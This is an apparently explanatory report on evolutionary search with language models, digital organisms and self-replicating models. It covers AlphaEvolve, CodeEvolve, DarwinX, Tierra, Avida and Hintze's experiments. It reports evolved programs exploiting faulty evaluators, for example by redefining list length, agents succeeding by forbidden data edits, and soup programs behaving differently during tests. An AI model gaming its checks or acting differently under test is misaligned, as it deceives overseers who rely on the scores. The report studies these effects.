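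Georgiev and colleagues also measured how parallelism and the choice of language model affect a search's speed and cost. On an inequality with a fast evaluator, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with two, but used more model calls in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. Running the cheap model many times was the most economical way to beat the record, with model costs of a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed in a cheaper model sometimes did better than runs with only the strongest, perhaps because different models produce different approaches.

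### Which parts of the search produce the gains

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outside researchers have built their own versions. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, released an open-source system and removed its parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Most of the detailed tests used the circle problem with 32 circles. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published score on this problem. Repeatedly prompting the model with the starting program, without evolution, did not beat it, and neither did a simple evolutionary loop. With 26 circles, the simple loop matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations.

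One of the parts gives the language model several successful programs besides the parent, with instructions to use their ideas in its change. Another shows it the parent's own ancestors. The search stayed below AlphaEvolve's score when the model was shown only the ancestors, but exceeded it when the model was shown only two or three other programs. With both, the search exceeded it in fewer evaluations. Mixing ideas from separate lineages is a form of recombination, and the result fits the theoretical argument that recombination raises the limit on how fast a population can improve. A language model can also avoid some of the damage from random mixing, since it can assess whether two pieces of code fit together.

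The search also needed its MAP-Elites archive to beat AlphaEvolve. It beat AlphaEvolve when islands exchanged programs only with their two neighbours in a ring. When each island exchanged programs with all the others, results were barely better on average than with no exchange. Assumpção and colleagues attribute this small gain to a loss of diversity when good programs spread to every island at once.

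These tests used three runs per setting, and the score differences were tiny. For 32 circles, AlphaEvolve's score is 2.93794 and CodeEvolve's best is 2.93957, which is 0.06% higher. An exact evaluator ranks the two correctly every time. If survival differed by the same proportion, the selection coefficient s would be about 0.0006, and drift would largely hide the difference in a population of 1,000 agents.

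CodeEvolve's records also show how often a language model's changes help. On three problems, when the system was refining good programs, between 16% and 28% of the new programs scored higher than their parents. The rate fell as the parents got better. On the 32-circle problem, 74% of changes to the weakest quarter of parents were improvements, but only 13% of changes to the best quarter were. Even 13% is far above the one useful change per 10,000 copies in the previous section's worked example, although it includes improvements of any size.

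A run evaluated about 750 programs for the 32 circles and about 2,700 for each of the other two problems. The best runs with a small open model cost $2 to $27 and took two hours to just over two days. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, they cost $17 to $77. For 26 circles, the small model passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls and $6, while the Gemini models did so after about 400 calls and $35.

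Robert Lange and colleagues designed ShinkaEvolve (2025), another open-source system, to need fewer samples. Assumpção and colleagues compared it with CodeEvolve and OpenEvolve, using the same small model and the same number of evaluations for each. CodeEvolve had the best result on six of nine problems. For 32 circles, it averaged 2.938 over three runs, against 2.849 for OpenEvolve and 2.532 for ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve beat CodeEvolve on one of the two inequality problems. The comparison comes from CodeEvolve's own developers. Because it used a fixed budget, it also doesn't measure how few samples each system needs to reach a given score.

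Search results can vary between runs even when the evaluator's scores are exact. On the other inequality problem, three runs of CodeEvolve with the same settings reached 94%, 88% and 89% of AlphaEvolve's score. The language model proposed different programs in each run, and a lucky idea early in a run can determine its final score.

### What the evaluator requires of people

Someone has to write the evaluation function, and a correct function may still be useless for guiding the search. Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 external mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, and published several papers on their discoveries. They usually ran several experiments per problem, using short runs to find and fix faults in the setup before committing to a run that could take days and thousands of model calls.

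One participant, a mathematician, wanted to cut all the edges of a geometric figure with as few planes as possible, so the score was the number of planes. The search easily found the obvious solution and then stalled, because an attempt that almost worked with one plane fewer scored no better than a hopeless one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team called the reward "too sparse". The mathematician suggested giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. The team member then proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still preferring complete ones.

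Georgiev and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders led to faster and more successful searches than a count of touching pairs, because it improved as the cylinders got closer, even before they touched.

They report that preparing a problem took only up to a few hours on average. That figure leaves out the time spent learning how to pose problems to the system, which they say they got better at with practice. Bäuerle and colleagues report that DeepMind's in-house experts spent many months learning to restate problems in forms the search could use. For example, asking for a good arrangement of spheres worked less well than asking for a program that improves an arrangement within a time limit. The team then built these lessons into an assistant that helps new users set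 up their experiments.

Knowledge of the subject also improved the results. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system always did much better when used by an expert in the particular problem than by someone else. In one case, they searched for the smallest set of points with a certain property in a q × q grid. Without a hint, the system found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. When they told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, a far larger number for large q, it soon came close to that number and eventually reached it. The hint improved the proposals while the evaluator stayed the same.

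### When the search exploits a faulty score

A search will use any evaluator error that raises the score. In Bäuerle and colleagues' study, one participant said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". One of the mathematicians found that an evolved program had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluation function, but the function relied on an object that the program supplied, so the change still raised the score. Other programs got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data.

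Some evaluator errors come from approximation. For example, if a problem requires a function that is positive everywhere, the evaluator cannot check every point, so it might check a few thousand. An evolved function can then be positive at all of those points and negative in between. Georgiev and colleagues found that the search exploited gaps of this kind, as well as unreliable answers from cheap language models that formed part of an evaluator.

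People can repair such faults once they notice them. The AlphaEvolve team collected common exploits and had a language model check each new setup for them before the run. The check caught many faults, but new exploits still appeared during the runs, so participants had to keep inspecting results and restarting experiments. A score's accuracy therefore depends partly on human attention during the search.

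### Evolving agents instead of programs

The same methods can evolve the harness of an AI agent, which is closer to what a self-replicating agent would pass on. Agents that edit their own code along a single line of descent tend to stop improving because early edits restrict later ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, instead keeps an archive of earlier agents. Zhang, Dai and colleagues explain in *DarwinX* (2026) that the Darwin Gödel Machine changes one parent at a time, scores the child against that parent, and uses more test tasks as confidence in an agent grows.

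Zhang and colleagues at the software company Salesforce developed DarwinX, which leaves the language model unchanged and evolves only the harness. They write that they mean "natural selection" literally, since nobody picks the winners by hand or supplies correct solutions. It is still a breeder scenario under Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's distinction, because people choose the benchmark, the benchmark's verifier determines fitness, and the DarwinX software selects which harness to change next. The variants do not start their own copies or pay for their computing. Losing variants stay in the archive in case one of their edits becomes useful later.

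A child must gain more than it loses across the tasks, and its total losses must stay within a set tolerance. Suppose the parent solves task A in three out of three attempts and task B in none, while the child solves each in two out of three. The child gains 2/3 on B and loses 1/3 on A. Its net gain is positive, but it passes only if the tolerance is at least 1/3. A language model then reads the records of the attempts and decides whether to promote the child. Failed attempts also guide the next edits, so the system uses information beyond the score.

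The benchmark scores are noisy because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues in which the pass rate on a set of real software problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, which is often as much as a single edit gains. Choosing the best of many noisy scores makes the problem worse. If 60 variants are all exactly as good as their parent, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will average 4.6 points above the parent's true level, and a search that selects by that score will keep a useless change.

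Repeated runs address this in two ways. Averaging k attempts per task divides the random error from those attempts by √k, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. Retesting the apparent winner on fresh attempts removes the advantage it got from being selected for its luck. In the example, the retest would on average show no gain. DarwinX first screens variants with three attempts per task, often on a subset of the tasks, and then confirms the ones it may use as parents with five attempts. Most variants fail the screening, so only a few need the larger test.

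The evolved harness raised the pass rate of a GPT-5.5 agent from 75.5% to 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published results list the original agent at the model's default reasoning effort and the evolved one at high effort, which may account for part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues point out that a different harness, run at a still higher effort setting, reached only 78.0%. But the search used the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation, so this result cannot show how well the harness works on other tasks.

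Two other experiments used separate tasks for the final test. In TerminalWorld, the score on the training tasks rose from about 50% to 100%, but most of this apparent improvement did not carry over to new tasks. The number of new tasks solved rose only from 25 to 28 out of 41, a difference that chance could easily explain. In WebArena-Infinity, where agents use web applications, the harness evolved on 300 artificial tasks and was then tested on 1,260 others. The pass rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, an increase too large to plausibly be noise.

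These two pass rates exclude successes the agents achieved by forbidden means, such as changing an application's stored data directly. The original agent had 120 such successes, 18% of all the tasks it appeared to solve, and the evolved agent had 17. Evolution under a score therefore does not always increase cheating, although Zhang and colleagues note that new safeguards in the software may have contributed to the decline.

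The experiments gave mixed evidence on whether recombination helps. In TerminalWorld, four specialised harnesses solved between 24 and 27 of the new tasks, and a merged harness solved 28. In WebArena-Infinity, DarwinX repeatedly tried to merge lineages but rejected every result, so the large gain came from successive edits within a single lineage.

### How cheap and how exact the evaluations are

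People often describe this kind of search as thousands of cheap, exact evaluations. That is a fair description of CodeEvolve on the circle problems, but the number of candidates varies by more than four orders of magnitude among the systems:

| Search | Candidates | One evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FunSearch | Millions | Up to 20 minutes on one processor |
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands | From seconds to about 100 compute-hours |
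| CodeEvolve, three problems | About 750 to 2,800 per run | Up to a minute by default in the comparison with ShinkaEvolve |
| DarwinX on WebArena-Infinity | 62 | Three attempts per task in screening and five in confirmation, judged by a language model |

DarwinX needed only 62 variants on WebArena-Infinity and kept 26 of them, but evaluating each variant required many attempts by an agent. If it had screened every variant on all 300 tasks, it would have made 55,800 attempts before any confirmation. On Terminal-Bench, one full confirmation takes 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks. On six tasks that only the evolved agent could solve, the original agent used a median of 89,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, confirming one variant would use about 40 million tokens.

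How exact a score is depends on what the evaluator measures. Adding up radii gives the same answer every time, and so does counting multiplications after rounding every number to the nearest integer or half-integer. An agent's pass rate varies from run to run, and a language model acting as judge can have a consistent bias that repeated scoring does not correct. Novikov and colleagues limit AlphaEvolve to tasks that a program can score automatically, which excludes tasks that require manual experiments.

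Even a noisy benchmark provides much more information per trial than survival did in the worked example. Under the same statistical test, and treating attempts as independent, detecting an increase in pass rate from 75.5% to 83.2%, a relative improvement of 10%, takes about 430 attempts with each version. The survival example needed 3,800 copies of each variant to detect a larger relative improvement of 20%, from a survival rate of 10% to 12%.

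## Digital organisms: survival alone compared with rewards for intermediate steps

A digital organism is a small program that copies itself, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer. Researchers set the rules for what helps the program survive, so they can change one rule and repeat the experiment. They can also follow thousands of generations in hours or days.

### Competition for memory and processor time

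Thomas Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", had room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. The program found its own beginning and end, reserved a free block of memory of the same size, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and started the copy as a separate program. About 375 such programs, with their unfinished offspring, filled the soup to 80%.

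From then on, a routine called the "slicer" gave each program a turn on the processor, so a program that needed fewer steps to copy itself could leave more offspring. Another routine, the "reaper", freed memory by killing the program at the head of a queue. New programs joined at the back, so the oldest usually died first, but a program that made errors moved toward the front. Ray set the copying process to change about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

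Almost any random change to a program in ordinary machine code breaks it. Ray therefore gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions, in which a program jumps to another passage by searching for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address. He did not score the programs. He argued that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms selected by a designer cannot discover ways of living that the designer did not think of.

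The parasites that soon appeared are his best example. One changed bit made a program treat a marker in its middle as its end, so its offspring received only the first 45 instructions and lacked the copying routine. Programs in Tierra could run their neighbours' code but not overwrite it, so the short program used a neighbour's copying routine, and it had far less to copy. Resistant programs of 79 instructions became common, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. Other programs evolved that took over the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

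Programs that needed no host also became shorter and faster. The shortest had 22 instructions and took 146 steps to make a copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. In one long run, a program evolved a loop that copied three instructions per pass instead of one, a technique human programmers use.

The rules of the soup rewarded each of these small savings. The ancestor spent ten steps on each instruction it copied, so an offspring one instruction shorter saved about 1.2% of the work. In a population of 375, random drift outweighs advantages well below 1/375 (0.27%), so selection could act on the saving. Whether programs shrank or grew also depended on Ray's rule for sharing processor time. Equal turns favoured short programs, but when longer programs got more processor time per instruction, programs grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions.

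No program evolved a skill unrelated to copying, such as arithmetic. Extra instructions for arithmetic would have slowed copying and brought no reward. The runs that favoured short programs also got stuck, some at 22 instructions and others at 27 or 30, even when Ray ran them much longer. He had hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animal life more than 500 million years ago, but wrote that his artificial world still fell far short of it.

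### Rewards for simpler functions in Avida

Avida, a later platform, lets experimenters give organisms extra processor time for solving problems. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study the evolution of EQU, a logic function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logical instruction is nand, which outputs a 0 only where both inputs are 1. EQU needs at least five nands, plus other instructions that move the data in the right order. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

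Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms that could copy themselves but perform no logic. Their genomes had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. A copy contained 0.225 mutations on average, and a run lasted 15,873 generations at the ancestor's copying speed. A newborn organism took either its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, and the previous occupant died. Because these deaths were random, an organism could gain an advantage only by copying itself faster.

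Performing a logic function gave an organism more energy, meaning more processor steps. The researchers set these rewards:

| Function | Fewest nands needed | Energy multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR with one input negated | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND with one input negated | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The software checked every output and gave a reward only if all 32 bits were correct. Each organism could earn the reward for a given function only once. The rewards multiplied, so an organism that performed all nine functions received 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the energy of an equally long organism that performed none.

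With all these rewards in place, 23 of 50 populations (46%) evolved EQU. In 50 other populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it. The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. Zero successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, which is far below 46%.

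In the EQU-only environment, organisms got no reward for a partly built EQU function, and the shortest route that Lenski and colleagues give from the ancestor to EQU takes 16 mutations. Noise does not explain the failure, because EQU would have multiplied an organism's energy by 32 in either environment, an advantage that would far outweigh drift once EQU had started to spread.

Because Avida records every birth, the researchers could trace how one population reached EQU. The lineage took 111 steps, counting only births in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had that genotype. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so a search that rejected every drop in fitness would have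 missed this route.

The first organism with EQU had 60 instructions. EQU depended on 35 of them, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The other populations that reached EQU took different routes, of 51 to 721 steps.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediate stages. They also tested how much the choice of rewards mattered by removing the reward for one or two simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34%, which was not significantly below the original 46%. The environment had to reward some of the simpler functions for EQU to evolve, but no particular one was essential.

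The experiment compares environments that reward partial progress with environments that do not. It does not compare survival with an external score, because the organisms in both sets of populations copied themselves and competed for space. For AI agents, a market where customers pay for small jobs as well as large ones would resemble the first kind of environment, while one where they pay only for a complete and complicated service would be closer to the second.

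### Neural networks that only have to stay alive

In their simplest survival-only experiment, Schmidgall and Hays evolved neural networks to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The population had 32 cells, each with room for one network. At every time step, each living network had a chance to place a mutated copy in a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 had lived, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants took over. The run took about a minute.

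The networks got no reward, but how long each one survived gave detailed information about its skill. A network that balanced the pole for 150 steps had 50% more chances to copy itself than one that lasted 100. Accidents also had little effect on survival, since a network died only when it let the pole fall.

Survival worked less well when chance had more influence. In a two-legged walking task, Schmidgall and Hays added random variation to the networks' movements. Average lifespan repeatedly rose and then crashed, and sometimes the population went extinct. They suspected that a single life was too small a sample to show whether a network was good. The population became much more stable when they mutated only 10% of copies and let copies land in any cell. Because most copies were identical, a good network got many lives and chance affected its overall results less, but fewer new variants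 appeared.

The rules for obtaining energy largely determined which skills evolved. In the tank game BattleZone, networks that only had to avoid death drove around aimlessly and kept away from enemies. When destroying an enemy replenished their energy, they evolved to destroy a median of 102 over five lives, comparable to many of the best published results, though several methods did better. The energy rule effectively tied survival to the game's score. In another task, a robot arm got energy by touching targets, and the survivors spun the arm rapidly so that it swept through every target position. When movement itself used energy, they evolved slow, precise movements instead.

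Schmidgall and Hays show the first solution they obtained for each task, so we cannot tell how often a run would succeed. They also report that some environments were hard to solve, especially when lives were short and chance played a large part.

Larger simulated worlds come closer to an open environment. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes experiments by Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Their agents were small neural networks on a grid that had to find food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. The researchers gave them no goal or learning signal, so their behaviour changed only through mutation from one generation to the next. In some experiments with food far from water, agents with a sense of direction evolved to travel back and forth between them. Better sensors also affected whether agents evolved to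 fight over resources. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) found that agents with vision evolved better foraging and attacking than agents without it.

The size of the world mattered as much as the sensors. In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished after early bad luck or the spread of a harmful mutation. Large worlds, with tens of thousands of agents, could withstand such losses. Population genetics predicts a similar effect because drift is weaker in large populations. Walsman also stresses that a large population is less likely to die out before anything useful appears.

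These worlds had no score, but food and water served a similar purpose. An agent that collected slightly more could leave more offspring, and a slightly longer trip could reach a little more food. By deciding where to put the food, the researchers also determined which skills would be useful.

### Problem solving in a digital soup

Some experiments start without any program that can copy itself. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated memory with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each. The system repeatedly placed two programs side by side, ran their combined code and put the result back in their places in memory. If the code happened to copy one program over the other, the copied program had reproduced.

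Before a program could interact, it had to calculate a polynomial, such as n² + n, for three values of n. Correct answers raised its chance of interacting from 0.3 to 1, minus a penalty for slow calculation. Solving the problem did not copy the program, so a solution could spread only if the program also contained working code for copying.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, studied how self-copying programs arise in a similar soup. The programs appeared with random mutation alone and with interaction alone, but they could spread widely only with interaction.

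In the polynomial experiment, the first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a compact copier that needed only a few bytes took over, which left room for calculation. When Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, this copier still took over because it withstood mutations better, but it did so more slowly. When they disabled the instruction it relied on, a more complex compact copier evolved. Without tasks, this second copier had still not taken over after ten million epochs, or rounds of the simulation. Rewarding calculation therefore also sped up the evolution of copying.

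The researchers divided the population into 32 niches, each with its own polynomial, and in 5% of interactions a program's partner came from the whole population. With no exchange between niches, no program solved anything harder than a linear polynomial. With 5% exchange, solutions to easy problems spread to niches with harder ones, where they became starting points. Too much exchange reduced success on the harder problems. When the researchers instead gave the whole population a single task, 32 times as many programs worked on each problem, but they solved only the simplest tasks, 15 at most.

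Much like the simpler rewards in Avida, the easier niches gave populations intermediate steps toward harder tasks. People chose the polynomials but did not have to plan the order in which populations solved them. A simple curriculum that began with n, n² and n³ did worse on the quadratic and cubic tasks than one that followed a common path through the evolved lineages.

Cicala and colleagues tried raising a program's chance of interacting as its answers got closer to the correct numbers, but neither the isolated populations nor the linked niches solved significantly more tasks. One likely reason is that a program whose answers are numerically close may have nothing like the loop that the correct calculation needs. The graded rule also weakened the reward for correct answers. A random answer is on average half the maximum distance from the target, which gives an interaction chance of about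 0.65 before the speed penalty. A correct program therefore has about 1.5 times the chance of a typical wrong one, compared with more than three times without grading.

The soup also provides a direct measure of how much self-copying interferes with calculation. In a control version, the system copied programs exactly and left them all 32 bytes for calculation. It solved the quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with 50–60% when programs had to copy themselves. For the cubic tasks, the rates were 21–31% in the control version and 4–7% with self-copying. Self-copying limits an AI agent less, because instructions for copying a few files take up little of its harness.

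In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently during the test. One part of the simulated processor held the input during the test but always held zero during reproduction. Some programs used this difference to reduce the speed penalty by stopping early in the test, but they kept running during reproduction.

### When a score points the wrong way

A score can also hinder progress. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley call an objective deceptive if it is "actively pointing the wrong way". They showed this with a simulated robot in a maze, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains. The obvious score is how close the robot gets to the goal, but the maze has dead ends near the goal, and robots that enter them score well. To get out, their descendants would have to move away from the goal and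 score worse, so selection removes those that do.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what earlier robots did, which in a maze can mean ending up somewhere new. Once many robots have ended up in the dead ends, ending there no longer earns a reward, and the search spreads to the rest of the maze. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared several methods in a maze it rated extremely hard, with 100 runs each. Searching by distance to the goal never succeeded, and neither did a random baseline, so dropping the misleading distance score was not enough by itself. Novelty search succeeded 48 times, and surprise search, which rewards departures from the trend in recent behaviour, succeeded 67 times.

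Novelty search still uses a dense score, because the software measures every robot and compares it with earlier ones. A person has to decide which differences count. Survival does not normally reward being different, although competition sometimes does. Tierra's parasites did well while hosts were common and failed when hosts became scarce, so there was an advantage in living in an uncommon way.

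Lehman and Stanley also proposed minimal-criterion search, which is closer to bare survival. Every candidate that meets a fixed condition may reproduce, and the rest may not. The method doesn't penalize passing candidates for doing worse on some measure of progress, so a lineage can back out of a dead end. If no candidate meets the condition at the start, the method has nothing to select.

Natural selection resembles this method only while variants that meet the condition reproduce about equally well. In a crowded soup like Tierra's, being able to copy was not enough to survive, because faster copiers displaced slower ones. Agents competing for the same hosting budget would face similar pressure, so a change that made them less efficient could eliminate them even if it was a step toward something useful.

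### Graded rewards and cheap generations

Every useful skill in these survival experiments evolved where small improvements helped a program live longer or copy itself more often, or where easier tasks led to harder ones. People set up those conditions, usually without specifying the final behaviour.

| Experiment | Did partial progress pay? | Size and length of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tierra | Yes for faster copying, no for unrelated skills | About 375 programs at first; short programs after roughly 1,000 generations |
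| Avida, all functions rewarded | Yes, through eight simpler functions | 3,600 organisms, 15,873 generations |
| Avida, only EQU rewarded | No | The same length, with more genotypes tested |
| Pole balancing by Schmidgall and Hays | Yes, through every extra moment of life | 32 cells, about 300 networks in total |
| Kempner Institute worlds | Yes, through food and water | Up to tens of thousands of agents, millions of time steps |
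| Polynomial soup | Yes, through linked niches with easier tasks | 524,288 programs, one million epochs |

Most of these runs also depended on very short generations. A generation in Tierra took about 300,000 processor steps, which Ray's laptop could run in a minute and a half, so a thousand generations took about a day. For AI agents with one-day generations, the same number would take 2.7 years, and an Avida run would take 43 years. With thirty-day generations, they would take 82 years and 1,300 years. These estimates assume that changes to the agents are no better than random mutation.

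The pole-balancing run needed far fewer generations. It tried 300 networks in 32 cells, which is about ten turnovers of the population and would take less than a year even with thirty-day generations. But a few random changes to a small network were enough to solve that task, and nearly all the networks that died did so because they lacked skill. In the earlier example, where agents' survival rises from 10% to 12%, accidents cause most deaths, and one improvement takes 69 generations to spread.

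## Populations of language models selected by reproduction or bankruptcy

Hintze ran this kind of experiment with self-replicating language models, and Pilgrim and colleagues ran it with language models in a simulated market. Selection depended on reproduction alone in only some of Hintze's populations. In his other experiments and in the market, it depended partly on a score or a bank balance.

### How a model passes on a text that trains its offspring

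A language model cannot normally read its own weights, so it cannot write them out for its offspring. Hintze borrowed a solution from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself and must use it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as something to copy into the offspring.

In Hintze's system, the genome is a description that a model writes out when it receives a fixed phrase. The surrounding software, which he calls the box, runs that text as a program. The program builds a new, untrained model and trains it to write the same text after the same phrase. The new model then writes out its own genome, and the cycle repeats.

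The model sometimes makes mistakes because it picks each character partly at random, and these mistakes are the mutations. To check that offspring inherit them, Hintze added comments, which the program ignores, to a genome. One offspring had a misspelled word in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

A model that has memorised its genome well makes fewer mistakes, so the way an organism trains its offspring also sets their mutation rate. The box applies the same rules to every organism and does not evaluate genomes. It also blocks organisms from accessing the network or each other's files, so an offspring must come from a genome rather than a copy of its parent's weights.

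### Selection by viable offspring alone

For the population experiment, Hintze deliberately built a poor copier, because a good one would have left little to improve. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. He also gave it 48 "genes", short lines that raise or lower training settings such as model size and learning rate. A mutation in the program code usually kills the offspring, but a mutation in a gene only changes a setting.

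The population had 100 places, and every organism received the same computing budget in each generation. Each organism used part of its budget to train itself and the rest to produce offspring, so those that used less on training could have more offspring. The ancestor had enough left for 24. The next 100 organisms were drawn at random from all the offspring, including some that would turn out not to work, and nothing else affected which organisms reproduced.

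The population nearly died out at the start, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable in generations 1 to 3. By generation 16, 88 organisms were viable and 92% of their offspring were exact copies.

Two mutations produced this improvement. The first made the model wider, and an organism with it produced 12 exact copies among 21 offspring, compared with 2 among 24 for the ancestor. The second raised the learning rate, and an organism with it produced 21 exact copies among 25 offspring. All 88 viable organisms in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

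Sixteen generations is far fewer than the 69 in the worked example, mainly because the advantages were much larger. Making six times as many exact copies corresponds to a selection coefficient of 5, compared with 0.2 there. Advantages that large are available only while a replicator copies poorly. When 92% of copies are already exact, perfect copying would add less than 9% more exact copies, although cheaper training could still increase the number of offspring.

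The signal also carried more information than a record of which organisms survived, because each organism made about two dozen offspring at once and the number that worked reflected how well it copied itself. Accidents mattered less than they would in an open environment, but a memory failure on the computing cluster destroyed the offspring of 39 organisms in the first generation.

The result comes from a single population, and another could improve faster, improve more slowly or die out. It also covers only one skill, copying, which improved because it directly determined the number of viable offspring. The organisms did not have to do anything else in the experiment.

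In the run that ended in extinction, Hintze started from the same ancestor and chose parents by how fast they replicated. Faster copying would have made an organism fitter if its offspring had worked equally well, but an organism can save the most computing by barely training. The score was dense, but its correlation with fitness had turned negative.

### Adding a score for a task

Hintze next asked whether a replicator could acquire a skill unrelated to copying. Running populations for hundreds of generations would have taken too many resources, so he followed single lineages and chose one offspring to continue at each step.

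The task was a simple game in which blocks fall toward an agent that moves left or right to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has four sensors with a gap between them, so it cannot always tell the sizes apart from one reading and has to remember earlier readings. A table of 64 letters in the genome controls its movements and memory. A random table handles about 47% of the 80 possible trials correctly, and the best table without memory handles 77.5%.

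In this lineage, Hintze supplied the score. At each step, the software scored the tables of 20 offspring on all 80 trials. It then tried the best-scoring offspring first and continued with one that could train a model and leave a viable offspring of its own. The score passed 80% at step 8, passed 90% at step 41 and reached 100% at step 107. By then the software had scored about 2,140 tables in some 171,000 trials.

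Selection for viability alone would not have favored better play, because a replicator with a hopeless table copied itself just as well as one with a perfect table. In Avida, by contrast, solving a problem brought extra processor time and therefore more offspring. The language model did not speed up the search, since scores rose about as fast when Hintze ran the same procedure on the table alone, with an ordinary program making the mutations.

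The lineage also needed a suitable source of variation. Its training program deliberately changed about four of the table's 64 letters per offspring and trained the model to reproduce the rest of the genome accurately. Hintze expects that a model that simply memorised its genome would have adapted much more slowly.

The parts that did not affect the score deteriorated. A mutation at step 2 doubled the computing needed for each copy. At step 97, the part of the program that varied the table was damaged and could no longer produce three of the twelve possible letters. Another lineage carried a short story as ignored text, which shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Selection may have favoured those deletions, since a shorter genome takes less computing to copy. The lineage that carried 100 facts had errors in 26 of them after 300 steps.

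An agent might lose unused skills in this way if a language model rewrites its files at every copy and drops instructions the agent doesn't need to survive. Copying the files exactly would avoid this loss.

### Exact copying and the end of adaptation

In another set of experiments, Hintze let organisms inherit their weights directly, which avoided training a new model for every offspring. The weights produced text containing a table for the same block game and a copying program that also made small random changes to the weights.

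Selection was strong, since each additional correct trial multiplied an organism's expected number of offspring by 1.2, the same advantage (s = 0.2) as in the worked example. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The viable organisms improved on average only from 50% of trials correct to between 57% and 60%.

The difficulty was the variation. Every viable organism had a score in every generation, so feedback was not lacking. But a random change to the weights could alter any part of the text, and the copying program took up 1,430 of its 2,030 bytes, so most changes that had any effect damaged the program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because broken copies accumulated faster than selection removed them.

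Twelve populations at that rate survived because each acquired a mutation that disabled the step that altered the weights. Carriers of the mutation made exact copies of themselves, so none of their offspring were broken, and they displaced the organisms that still mutated. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to offspring identical to their parents, but all 80 populations in that test died out.

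These results are a serious problem for the idea that copied models will keep improving under selection. When most changes are harmful, exact copies do better in the short term, but they leave no variation for selection to act on later.

### The cost of training a real model's offspring

Hintze tried to copy the pre-trained model Qwen3-0.6B-Base. With 0.6 billion parameters, it is very small by current standards but about 500 times as large as his next largest organism. Its knowledge would not fit into a genome, so the parent generated a large collection of text, and the child learned to match the parent's predictions on that text while also learning to write out the genome.

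The child that recovered a third of its parent's margin over chance in two days had trained on 2 billion tokens, at a cost of $100 to $200. It learned the genome well. Hintze's best-fitting curve for the recovered share levels off at about 41% as the child trains on more text. A straight line also fits the data, so the ceiling is uncertain.

More training also quickly adds time and expense. Training one child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and Hintze estimates that 100 such children would take about four and a half years on a single consumer card. Repeating his population experiment of 100 organisms over 16 generations would cost between $160,000 and $320,000, even with only 2 billion tokens per child. The models' knowledge would probably also shrink with each generation.

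The smallest model to write a working genome had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model that was copied. Models small enough to reproduce by this kind of training therefore cannot yet design the process.

### Twenty agents in a market

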